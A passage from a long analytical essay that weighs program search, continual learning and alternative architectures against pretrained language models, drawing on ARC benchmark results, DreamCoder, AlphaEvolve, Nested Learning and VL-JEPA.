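| The same 10-step program as 3 calls to routines, in a library of 110 | 1.3 × 10⁶ | about 1.3 seconds |

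The guide in the fourth row is a network that predicts from the examples which operations are likely to help. It greatly reduces the search but can rule out the correct program. If it keeps the right operation 95 percent of the time at each step, the search will miss about 40 percent of ten-step programs.

The last row depends on a growing library. A solver that stores each useful combination of operations it finds as a single routine can later write a long program in a few calls. But every stored routine also slows other searches. With ten extra routines, searching through all the ten-step programs takes 2.6 times as long, so a routine is worth keeping only if the solver uses it often.

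If a system doesn't learn its own library, people have to supply one. The program that won Chollet's first public competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles.

### DreamCoder's cycle

In 2020, Kevin Ellis, Catherine Wong and colleagues published DreamCoder, which combines a learned guide with a growing library. The user gives DreamCoder a collection of tasks and a few basic operations, and it then repeats three stages.

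While "awake", it looks for programs that solve the tasks, trying the ones that its guide network considers likely first.

Next, DreamCoder compresses its successful programs by looking for pieces they share. It rewrites the programs in equivalent forms to find these pieces, because the same idea can be written in different ways. If a piece of four operations occurs in six programs, replacing it with one call saves three operations each time, or 18 in all. Defining the new routine takes four operations, so the net saving is 14, and DreamCoder adds the routine to its library.

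In the last stage, DreamCoder "dreams" by running random programs built from its current library, which produces new tasks with known solutions. The guide trains on these and on the tasks DreamCoder has already solved. With a better guide and a richer library, DreamCoder can then solve harder tasks in the next round.

In one experiment, DreamCoder learned to process lists of numbers. It built routines that used earlier ones and eventually wrote a program that sorts a list. Written in the original operations, that program has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that blind search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. In another experiment, they gave DreamCoder 60 formulas, mostly from school physics. Over eight cycles, it invented parts of vector algebra and then found programs for 93 percent of the formulas.

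DreamCoder's guide began with random weights, so it reused nothing from a language model. But the researchers helped DreamCoder a lot by choosing tasks with clean data, exact answers and a useful spread of difficulty. If it were given only the hard tasks, it would probably solve none of them, so it would have no solutions to compress and no better library in the next cycle.

### AlphaEvolve: a language model as the guide

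A language model trained on a lot of code can guide a search without this slow build-up. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with a working program and an evaluator, which is software that scores any candidate program. It gives Google's Gemini models some of its best programs so far and prompts them for an improvement, then runs and scores the new version. It adds good programs to a store, draws its next examples from there, and repeats the process. The language models' weights don't change during the search, so everything AlphaEvolve learns about the problem is in the programs.

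AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 tables with 7 × 7 = 49. Like Strassen's method, AlphaEvolve's can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger tables. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and reported that it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. According to the company, a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve discovered recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

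AlphaEvolve's results got worse when DeepMind removed the evolving store of programs or used only a smaller language model. AlphaEvolve therefore supports Chollet's belief in program search, but it also supports those who want to build on pretrained models. It works only where a computer can score the answer, as does reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

### Ndea and "symbolic descent"

In January 2025 Chollet started a company, Ndea, with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software firm Zapier. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns* described a plan to combine deep learning with program synthesis. This milder version of Chollet's programme keeps neural networks as guides, much as DreamCoder does, and could use a pretrained model in that role.

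The later version goes much further. In a post on X on 3 April 2026, Ndea said it was trying to build a new branch of machine learning, "An alternative to Deep Learning itself", using what it calls symbolic descent. Four days later it released a podcast interview with Ellis about DreamCoder, so the company is still interested in the older approach.

The name refers to gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, which works because weights can change by tiny amounts. If raising a weight by 0.01 lowers the error slightly, the software can raise it further. Programs can't be adjusted this gradually. In the small puzzle, replacing "let the cells fall" with "mirror left to right" changes the whole output at once. A program one step away from correct may also score no better than a random one. To deserve the name, a method would need some way to tell which change to a program leads toward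 a better one, without testing every change.

Ndea has not publicly explained how it would do this. According to Summify's automated summary of an interview, Chollet wants to replace fitted curves with the most concise symbolic models that explain the data, and expects them to need less training data, run more efficiently and generalise better. As of December 2026 there appears to be no paper, code or benchmark result for symbolic descent, so outsiders cannot yet check whether it achieves these aims.

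### What the three ARC benchmarks test

Chollet's benchmarks are a fair test of his argument, perhaps the fairest available. He designed them to reward learning from a few examples and to make preparation useless. He and Knoop founded and run ARC Prize, so any high scores it reports for language models are evidence against their own expectations.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark from 2019, shows usually about three pairs of input and output grids, then a new input whose output the solver must draw. Every puzzle has its own rule for turning the input into the output. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours. The solver gets two attempts. Two people who tried the private set scored 97 and 98 percent.

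ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in early 2025, keeps the format but uses more complex rules. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out what the controls do, infer the goal and then reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions the player uses, which makes it closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a count of correct answers.

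For five years, results on version 1 were much as Chollet had predicted. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger and more capable model, scored about 5 percent in 2024. Then researchers added search. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. ARC Prize measured his system at a little over 40 percent. That December OpenAI's o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, reached 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles, while people can take the test without such training.

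### The 2025 competition

ARC Prize's yearly competition limits how much computation each entry can use, so it tests efficiency better than commercial models' scores do. In 2025, 1,455 teams competed on version 2. The winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of Nvidia, scored 24.03 percent at about 20 cents a puzzle.

Their entry was a fine-tuned version of a pretrained model with about 4 billion weights, according to NVIDIA. They generated many artificial puzzles to train it on. They also used test-time training, in which the software adjusts the weights again on each new puzzle's examples before answering. *ARC Prize 2025* describes this as a kind of program search in which the weights are the program. The next two entries, which scored 16.5 and 12.6 percent, also adapted or refined neural networks for each puzzle.

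SOAR, which took second place among the paper awards, searches for programs in the ordinary sense. Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer had a language model write Python programs for a puzzle, run them, and revise the ones that came close. They then fine-tuned the model on its own search attempts. SOAR can also learn from programs that fail, because each one correctly solves a different puzzle whose answers are the outputs it produced. This resembles DreamCoder's dreaming, except that SOAR starts with a pretrained model and DreamCoder starts with a network of random weights.

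*ARC Prize 2025* credits SOAR with improving open models on version 1 "by up to 52%", but SOAR's own paper gives 52 percent as the share of public test puzzles it solved. Those puzzles have been online since 2019, so a pretrained model may have seen some of them, but it is harder to explain the improvement from one round of self-training to the next by such exposure.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, took third place among the papers and uses no pretraining. For each puzzle it creates a new network with 76,000 random weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than the winning entry's model has. It trains the network to reproduce that puzzle's grids while penalising the amount of information needed to do so. The network also generates a grid to fill the place of the missing one, and this is the answer. The method applies minimum description length, using gradient descent instead of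 a search over symbols.

CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. It solved 20 percent of version 1's evaluation puzzles, about 34 percent of the easier set that other systems use for training, and 4 percent of version 2. Solving any of them with no other data is remarkable, although its design does include knowledge about grids, such as that a rule usually stays the same when colours are swapped. The Tiny Recursive Model, which also starts from random weights, did somewhat better on version 2, but neither came close to the winner's score.

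Two runners-up combined language models with ideas from the older research. Jeremy Berman's system evolves solutions written in plain English. Eric Pang's system writes them in Python and, like DreamCoder, builds a library of useful routines as it goes.

### How frontier models caught up

Developers working outside the competition's limits had already found that more search raises scores. The company Poetiq built software that makes Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose, check and revise its answers. ARC Prize found that this software raised the score on version 2 from 31 to 54 percent and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31.

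General-purpose models passed that score within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent on version 2 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the 24 percent, because commercial models run on a semi-private test set that their developers' servers have processed, while competition entries run offline on a fully private one.

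| Model | Date in 2026 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
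| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The figures for version 3 are hard to compare because ARC Prize tests models in two ways. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter set-up also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent in the Standard set-up, and GPT-6 scored 99.95 percent with the Provider Adapter. The table does not give the set-up for the later models.

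On the Standard set-up, no model scored even 1 percent at the launch in March. ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark first reported a best score of 0.37 percent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and an April revision reported 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one common failure, in which a model correctly works out what an action does but misunderstands the game as a whole. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent on this set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. No higher Standard score appears to have been published by early December.

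Before GPT-6 came out, OpenAI complained about the Standard set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done, and that the official test had made GPT-5.6 discard its reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent as though both models had taken the same test.

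Both complaints are fair. The Standard set-up is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. But people playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what a complete system can learn. Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 against about $26,000 for its best Standard run. Even going by the lower score, the rise from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent took less than six months.

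A high score on version 2 also doesn't guarantee one on version 3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, solved more than four fifths of version 2 but almost nothing in version 3's games. Some of that gap may come from how ARC Prize ran the test, but the gap suggests that the games measure something the grids don't.

### Whether pretrained models won, or program search did

Pretrained models seem to have won. Every system near the top of ARC Prize's table is built on one, even though a sceptic designed the tests. The winning entry in the 2025 competition, where computation was scarce, also started from a pretrained model. In January 2026, ARC Prize hoped that version 3 would stimulate "entirely novel ideas", but within eight months a language model with better memory had come close to a perfect score on it.

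Chollet's supporters can answer that language models won by starting to search for programs. Scaling raised the score on version 1 by only about 5 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, and the large gains came once systems could try solutions and revise them. *ARC Prize 2025* suggests treating a model's written reasoning as a program in natural language. In a more literal example, ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

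The history of version 1 supports this second reading, but the reading becomes hard to test if any chain of reasoning counts as a program, because a paragraph of reasoning can't be run on the examples to check that it works, as a Python function can. One Astra result also fits this reading poorly. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent under the Provider Adapter, according to The Next Web. Astra could still try moves and watch what happened, so it may have been searching by playing, but it evidently didn't need long deliberation before each move.

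Code helps smaller systems as well. In June, the first milestone prize for version 3 went to a team from Tufa Labs that used an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which writes and runs its own Python as it plays. ARC Prize notes that the other two winners had their models pick an action directly, so writing code is not the only way to do well. The Tufa team found that handmade tools made the model worse, which is weak evidence against the older approach to program synthesis, in which people supplied the operations.

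Another defence of Chollet is that the scores overstate how well these models learn. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right ARC colour names for numbered cells, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so ARC data must have been well represented in its training. ARC Prize believes this helps models on the first two versions but cannot measure by how much. Developers could also have trained models on many games like those in version 3. If they did, the models acquired some of their skill before the test began, and their efficiency in Chollet's sense is lower than the scores suggest. But Chollet meant the tests to be impossible to prepare for. If preparation explains the scores, the tests failed in that aim and can no longer show that language models lack what he says they lack.

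None of these results tests Ndea's claim that it can replace deep learning. The closest comparison is with systems that use no pretraining. The best score *ARC Prize 2025* reports for such a system on version 2 is 8 percent, by the Tiny Recursive Model. A symbolic learner that started from nothing and scored far above that on a similar budget would be the first real evidence for the claim.

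## The case that pretrained models will remain the base

All four successor programmes start from the claim that language models lack something important. Pretrained models could still survive if developers can add the missing part. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that leading laboratories won't risk a new method while bigger language models keep giving better results. If the improvement stopped, the essay argues, the laboratories would spend a few months trying alternatives they already had, and progress would then resume from where language models had left off.

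This explains why large companies stay with pretraining, but it doesn't show that pretraining is the best method. It also depends on the next method being able to build on language models. Byrnes instead expects a method that reuses nothing from them and surpasses them after starting far behind.

### What researchers think about scaling

In the best-known survey on this question, 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran the survey for its March 2025 report, written by 24 researchers. Fortune (2025) took the result as support for LeCun's view that bigger language models won't reach human-level AI.

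The wording supports a weaker conclusion because it covers all current approaches, not just language models, and concerns only scaling. A researcher who expects AGI to come from a pretrained model with a better memory could consistently answer "very unlikely". The result therefore counts against the idea that size alone is enough, but it doesn't show whether researchers expect developers to replace pretrained models or add to them.

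The sample is also limited. According to a summary by Teun van der Weij, 67 percent of the 475 respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76 percent may describe far fewer than 475 people. AAAI (2025) notes that only 31 percent, or about 150 people, answered the questions on embodied AI.

The survey predates the results of 2026, but doubts about scaling have continued. In November, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's long-running study of AI had found that scaling was hitting limits. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* disagrees, finding "little hard evidence" that scaling will stop working soon and calling the sceptics' case a hunch.

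### The record so far

Critics have repeatedly named things that language models couldn't do, and developers have then built language models that do them. Chollet's ARC puzzles are the clearest example.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress on longer tasks. It gives models software and research tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

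The same analysis forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their computing. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing.

METR can no longer tell us much about whether this has happened. In January METR (2026) enlarged its task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error. But it soon described even the larger set as "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models solve almost all of it. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that some models may appear late or not at all, and as of early October its last logged update was from May. These measurements are good evidence of rapid progress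 up to the spring of 2026, but they tell us little about models released since.

A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody will check. METR publishes a second horizon for 80 percent success, which Metavert notes is always much shorter.

In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and he adds that Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one newsletter's account, and mathematicians would still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. If the proof holds up, it would be very hard to argue that models trained on human text can't go beyond what people already know.

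Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that better pretraining makes every later stage easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it learns by trial and error. Training on human games gave AlphaStar a similar advantage. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replies in the same article that the laws relating scale to performance are only observed trends, like Moore's law, and that this one has begun to fade. He is right that nothing guarantees the trend, but the results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. They could still be consistent with weaker gains from pretraining alone, because developers were adding reinforcement learning at the same time.

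A better reply from advocates of a successor is that none of these tests resembles open-ended work. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes proposes that an AI should write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He compares today's systems to people who could each do parts of this job but needed angels to step in repeatedly and assign the next task. Even some enthusiasts accept a version of this point. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says AGI has already arrived, but he means an AI that could make a viral app briefly worth a billion dollars. He puts the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

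Puzzles and proofs do differ from starting a company, because someone else chooses the problem and a computer can check the answer. Byrnes's test captures this difference well, but it is a poor measure of progress because very few people could pass it, and a model could improve for years while still failing it. Byrnes also says that language models will never manage such projects, whatever developers add to them, but he presents this as his belief and doesn't argue for it in the essay.

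### Adding continual learning to a pretrained model

The missing ability critics cite most often is learning during use. The 2025 survey panel also listed it, along with long-term planning and a structured memory of past events, according to The Decoder. If learning during use can be added to existing weights, one of the main reasons for starting from zero disappears.

The most developed attempt is *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google researchers. It compares a language model to a patient who can't form new long-term memories and remembers only the distant past and the last few minutes. A transformer similarly has two kinds of memory. Its attention layers can look back at any token in the current text but lose that text when the session ends. Its feed-forward blocks hold what the model learned in pretraining and don't change during use.

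Behrouz and colleagues fill the gap with memories that change at different speeds. They replace each feed-forward block with a chain of several, so that each block works on the output of the one before:

*y* = block₃(block₂(block₁(*x*)))

Each block has its own interval, *C*. The software works out corrections for every token, as in pretraining, but applies them to a block only once every *C* tokens:

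new weights = old weights − α × (sum of the corrections from the last *C* tokens)

Suppose the intervals are 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, and the model reads 50,000 tokens about the grammar of a new language. The fast block changes 100 times, the middle block 10 times and the slow block once. After 5,000 tokens about a second language, the fast block has changed another 10 times and may have lost much of the first grammar, but the slow block hasn't changed again. The blocks also learn their starting weights together, which gives the model a way to bring knowledge back from a slow block to a fast one.

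An ordinary transformer is a special case of this design, with one block that never updates. A developer can therefore copy a pretrained model's weights into the new blocks and keep updating them. Behrouz and colleagues did this with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, then trained the modified models on another 15 billion tokens. By the European Commission's formula, this additional training took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the larger model, which has 8 billion weights. That is roughly a hundredth of the compute in the Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion weights.

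In one test, the models learned to translate Kalamang and Manchu, two languages with very few speakers, into English from material supplied during use. When they learned one language at a time, the modified versions matched or beat an ordinary Llama with the same additional training. When they learned the two languages one after the other, the ordinary Llama scored almost as low as it had without the material. Each extra level of memory helped, and with three extra levels the modified model came close to the score the ordinary one had reached on each language separately.

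Behrouz and colleagues also had the models sort text into categories introduced in stages. The three datasets were customer queries with 150 possible purposes, banking queries with 77, and encyclopedia entries on 70 topics. The modified Llama beat the ordinary one on all three. It also beat two methods designed to prevent forgetting, one of which protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

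These results support adding to pretrained models, because most of the modified Llama's knowledge comes from copied weights. The researchers use the name Hope for two versions of their own model. The full version replaces attention with a small memory that rewrites itself as it processes text and sets its own learning rate. The continual learning tests used a simpler version that kept Llama's attention. In a separate test of full Hope models trained from random weights, removing the chain of blocks lowered average accuracy on reasoning questions only from 58.1 to 57.3 percent. The chain therefore matters much more for retaining new material than for general ability.

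Behrouz and colleagues say they have not "solved" catastrophic forgetting. A network has limited room, so it must lose something to store something new. Their method also imitates only the first stage of human memory formation, which happens during or soon after an experience. They leave out the later stage, in which the brain replays the day's events during sleep, although they consider it at least as important. Their test with two languages is also short for a system that is supposed to keep learning for years.

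The self-rewriting part may be harder to extend. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts it to images and reports that the unrestricted version runs into a "stability barrier", which the researchers overcame by controlling the size of each update. This kind of problem is unsurprising when a memory's content and the rule for changing it can alter each other.

Other work from 2026 suggests that no single addition is enough yet. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests several approaches on new subjects, on facts that go out of date, and on tasks where an agent builds up experience:

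| Approach | What it did well | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Adapted quickly to each new stage | Got worse on later tasks |
| Distillation (training a model on a teacher's outputs) | Accumulated knowledge steadily | Struggled to replace outdated facts |
| Compressing the context | Saved computation | Barely improved learning of new tasks |
| Reinforcement learning during use | Adapted best to changed facts | Was sensitive to unreliable rewards |

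The strengths are complementary, so a combination might do better than any one alone. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examines the narrower problem of writing facts into a model one after another, each on top of weights that earlier facts have already changed. Varied examples of a fact helped the model use it in new questions more than repeating the same sentence did. Models sometimes stopped giving a correct answer but still assigned it a higher probability than they had before learning it. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve a fact that is still partly there, which should be easier to repair than a complete loss.

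Byrnes would say that this aims too low. He points out that a person who takes over an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within hours, without a research project to help. Sorting new kinds of banking query falls far short of that. Sutton's work on loss of plasticity also raises the concern that heavily trained weights may gradually become worse at learning anything. Neither objection rules out a pretrained model acquiring this ability, but nobody has yet demonstrated one that learns a whole job this way.

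### Whether a different network would do better

Another way to test the case for pretrained models is to change the network and keep the rest. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so it becomes expensive on long texts. Recurrent networks, and the closely related state-space models such as Mamba, instead carry a memory of fixed size from token to token. In a simple version, the memory is a table of numbers, *M*. Each token produces a key *k*, which acts as a label, and a value *v*, the content to store under it:

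*M* ← *M* + *vk*ᵀ

Multiplying the table by a key retrieves the value stored under it. The computation per token stays the same however long the text is, but the table can fill up. If each key has only two numbers, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) don't interfere with each other, but any third key overlaps with at least one of them and retrieves a mixture of stored values.

Behrouz and colleagues trained many designs from random weights on the same text, which provides a useful check on the argument that data and scale set the limit, so such designs can only match transformers. In the table below, the averages cover common-sense and reading questions, and the last two columns report separate recall tests. RWKV-7 is a recurrent network, and Titans is an earlier design with a deeper memory from some of the same researchers.

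| Design | Average, 760 million weights | Average, 1.3 billion weights | Recalling facts from documents (FDA) | Finding one of several items in 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1 | 53.4 | 67.3 | 61.4 |
| RWKV-7 | 50.6 | 55.3 | 32.8 | 9.6 |
| Titans | 51.7 | 56.8 | 37.6 | 8.2 |
| Hope | 52.3 | 58.0 | 41.9 | 14.8 |

The newer designs outscored the transformer on the general questions, and Hope's lead grew from about 2 points at the smaller size to nearly 5 at the larger. But the transformer was far better at retrieving exact details from a text, which matters a lot for an agent keeping track of a long project. The version of Hope that keeps attention scored 60.8 on the last test, almost the same as the transformer. For now, modifying the transformer looks like a better choice than replacing it.

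The developers ran these tests themselves, on tiny models. Training 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/13,000 of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for the most advanced models. Behrouz and colleagues themselves don't expect recurrent networks whose memory is a simple table to beat attention as models and data grow, because the table can't keep every past token, as attention does.

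Architecture can also be a limit, along with data and scale. In one test, networks had to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The transformer scored 46 percent on one set of strings and zero on another, while an LSTM and Hope got everything right. This weakness may not matter much in practice, because a language model can write a few lines of code to count the ones.

Advocates of a successor can still argue that the training objective all these networks share may be limiting them. A researcher could test this by changing what the network learns to predict while keeping the network and the data fixed. LeCun and Silver change both the objective and the data, so their results don't isolate the effect of the objective.

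The reply does little to weaken this section's main claim. If a recurrent network did overtake the transformer, developers could not reuse the old weights, but they would still train the new network on text and then adapt it, so the result would be another pretrained language model.

### Language models as the discoverers of a successor

Pretrained models might also matter by helping to find the next method. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that he expected someone to find a new architecture that would improve on transformers as much as transformers had improved on LSTMs, and suggested using AI to help look for it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat, because fourteen months earlier Altman had said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and notes that Altman didn't claim to have found such an architecture.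 But Altman's comparison suggests a better network for pretraining, a much smaller change than Sutton or Byrnes has in mind.

AlphaEvolve has found algorithms using language models, and DeepMind's search for a better learning rule succeeded without them. Both projects started with a clear score to improve. A search for a new general learning method lacks an equally good score, because promising ideas may do badly on small tests while poor ones do well.

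Byrnes argues that useful ideas can be simple and still take a very long time to discover, in answer to people who think that a much better method would already have been found if it existed. He gives the examples of wheels on suitcases and the Riemann Hypothesis, which had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize, and notes that a proof might be hard to find without being complicated. He expects language models to be just another research tool in the search for a better method.

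If Mowshowitz's report is right, that example now supports the other side, because a language model, working with a mathematician, would have found something that people had failed to find for more than 160 years. Byrnes could fairly answer that the Riemann Hypothesis is a precise statement with a proof that a computer can check, while nobody can state precisely what the missing learning method has to do. But if he is also right that the method needs only a gaming graphics card, each candidate would take little computing power to test. AI agents could then test a huge number of them, and automated search should be more promising for this problem than for most others.

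Byrnes adds that he isn't sure he would care if language models did make the discovery, because his main concern is what happens afterwards. Such a discovery wouldn't mean that the successor reuses a pretrained model, since a language model could invent a learning method that starts from random weights and uses no human text.

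## What the proposed successors already take from existing models

LeCun, Silver and Chollet each describe a successor that could do without the pretrained language model, but published systems in all three lines of research contain parts of a language model or use one as a guide. Other systems build on pretrained vision models, which also reuses past compute, though those models may have learned nothing from text. Researchers have rarely tested how much worse these systems would be without the pretrained parts.

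### How VL-JEPA uses borrowed networks

A conventional vision-language model takes in a video and a question and writes its answer one token at a time. In *VL-JEPA*, Chen, Shukor, LeCun and colleagues (2025), most of them then at Meta, present a model that predicts a representation of the answer instead. In their example, someone asks what will happen if a light switch goes down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both good answers but have no words in common. A good text encoder places them close together, so the model has one target to predict instead of two.

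The model has three main networks:

*s*_video = vision encoder(video)

*ŝ* = predictor(*s*_video, question)

*s* = text encoder(answer)

Training brings the prediction *ŝ* closer to *s*. When a user wants an answer in words, a small decoder converts *ŝ* into text.

All three networks start from pretrained weights. The vision encoder is a version of V-JEPA 2 with 304 million weights, which training leaves unchanged. The predictor starts as the last 8 of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and uses Llama's way of turning words into numbers. The text encoder starts as EmbeddingGemma-300M, a Google model that converts text into representations. Training still updates it, but at a twentieth of the normal learning rate.

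Because the text encoder can change, it could collapse and give every answer the same representation. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a loss called InfoNCE, which compares each prediction with all the answers in a training batch. In one direction (the model also applies it in reverse), it is

loss = −log [exp(*m*_right) ÷ sum of exp(*m*) over all the answers]

where *m* measures how well the prediction matches an answer. Suppose it matches the right answer with a score of 3 and two wrong ones with scores of 1 and 0. The fraction is 20.1 ÷ 23.8, or 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the encoder collapsed, all three scores would be equal and the loss would rise to 1.10.

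The finished model has 1.6 billion weights. Before any training aimed at the test datasets, it averaged 52.5 percent accuracy on eight video classification benchmarks, compared with 44.7 percent for the best competitor, the largest version of Meta's Perception Encoder. It did best at recognising movement and was weaker where the appearance of a scene is enough to identify the answer. It can also follow a video continuously and write a description only when its representation of the video changes, which reduced the number of descriptions by a factor of 2.85 without a loss of quality.

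After further training, it did about as well as older vision-language models such as InstructBLIP on questions about images. Chen and colleagues haven't tested it on reasoning, tool use or work as an agent, so they don't claim it can replace such models in general.

The VL-JEPA paper also directly compares predicting tokens with predicting representations. Both models used the same frozen Perception Encoder, training data and number of steps. The token-predicting model used all of Llama-3.2-1B, while VL-JEPA predicted representations with half of Llama's layers, so it had about half as many trainable weights. The two performed roughly equally after 500,000 examples. After 15 million, VL-JEPA scored 14.8 on a measure of how closely captions agree with reference captions, and the token-predicting model scored 7.1. The right label was among VL-JEPA's top five guesses 41.0 percent of the time,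 compared with 27.2 percent for the token-predicting model.

This is good evidence for predicting representations, at least at this small scale, but not for doing so without language models. VL-JEPA reused less of Llama than the model it was compared with, but its targets apparently came from another pretrained network, a sentence encoder that already placed sentences with similar meanings close together. The other model was trained without such an encoder, so some of VL-JEPA's advantage may come from the encoder rather than from the training objective.

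### What changed without Llama's weights

Chen and colleagues also trained a version whose predictor layers started from random weights. It scored 0.8 points higher than the standard version on classifying videos and 0.2 points higher on finding a video from a description, but 1.9 points lower on answering questions about images. They give no margins of error, so the two small gains may be noise.

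Llama's layers therefore seem to have contributed very little to recognising what is in a video. This is more surprising because the runs used only 5 million examples and skipped the main pretraining stage. Short runs should favour pretrained weights, since a randomly initialised network has less time to catch up.

The loss on questions is probably real, though. A predictor with only four of Llama's layers scored 3 points higher on the questions than the random one, which presumably had eight layers. The questions were also mostly about counting objects and comparing their colours or positions, where general knowledge from text helps little. And Chen and colleagues don't say whether the random version kept Llama's representations of individual words.

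The choice of text encoder mattered much more. Keeping EmbeddingGemma completely frozen lowered classification accuracy by 7.3 points. In another set of short runs, replacing it with the text half of the largest Perception Encoder raised accuracy from 19.5 to 33.9 percent. That encoder had learned from text paired with images, so its representations already suited the task. Chen and colleagues didn't try a text or vision encoder with random weights, so their experiments don't show how well the model would do without a pretrained one.

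*TrajPred* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the design to recognise what surgical instruments are doing to tissue, and kept this part. It freezes EmbeddingGemma and trains only a few extra inputs to it, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

VL-JEPA probably also inherited something from existing models through its training data, which included instructional videos with generated captions. Existing models presumably wrote those captions. If so, a version that started entirely from random weights would still have learned from those models.

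### Inheriting vision without language

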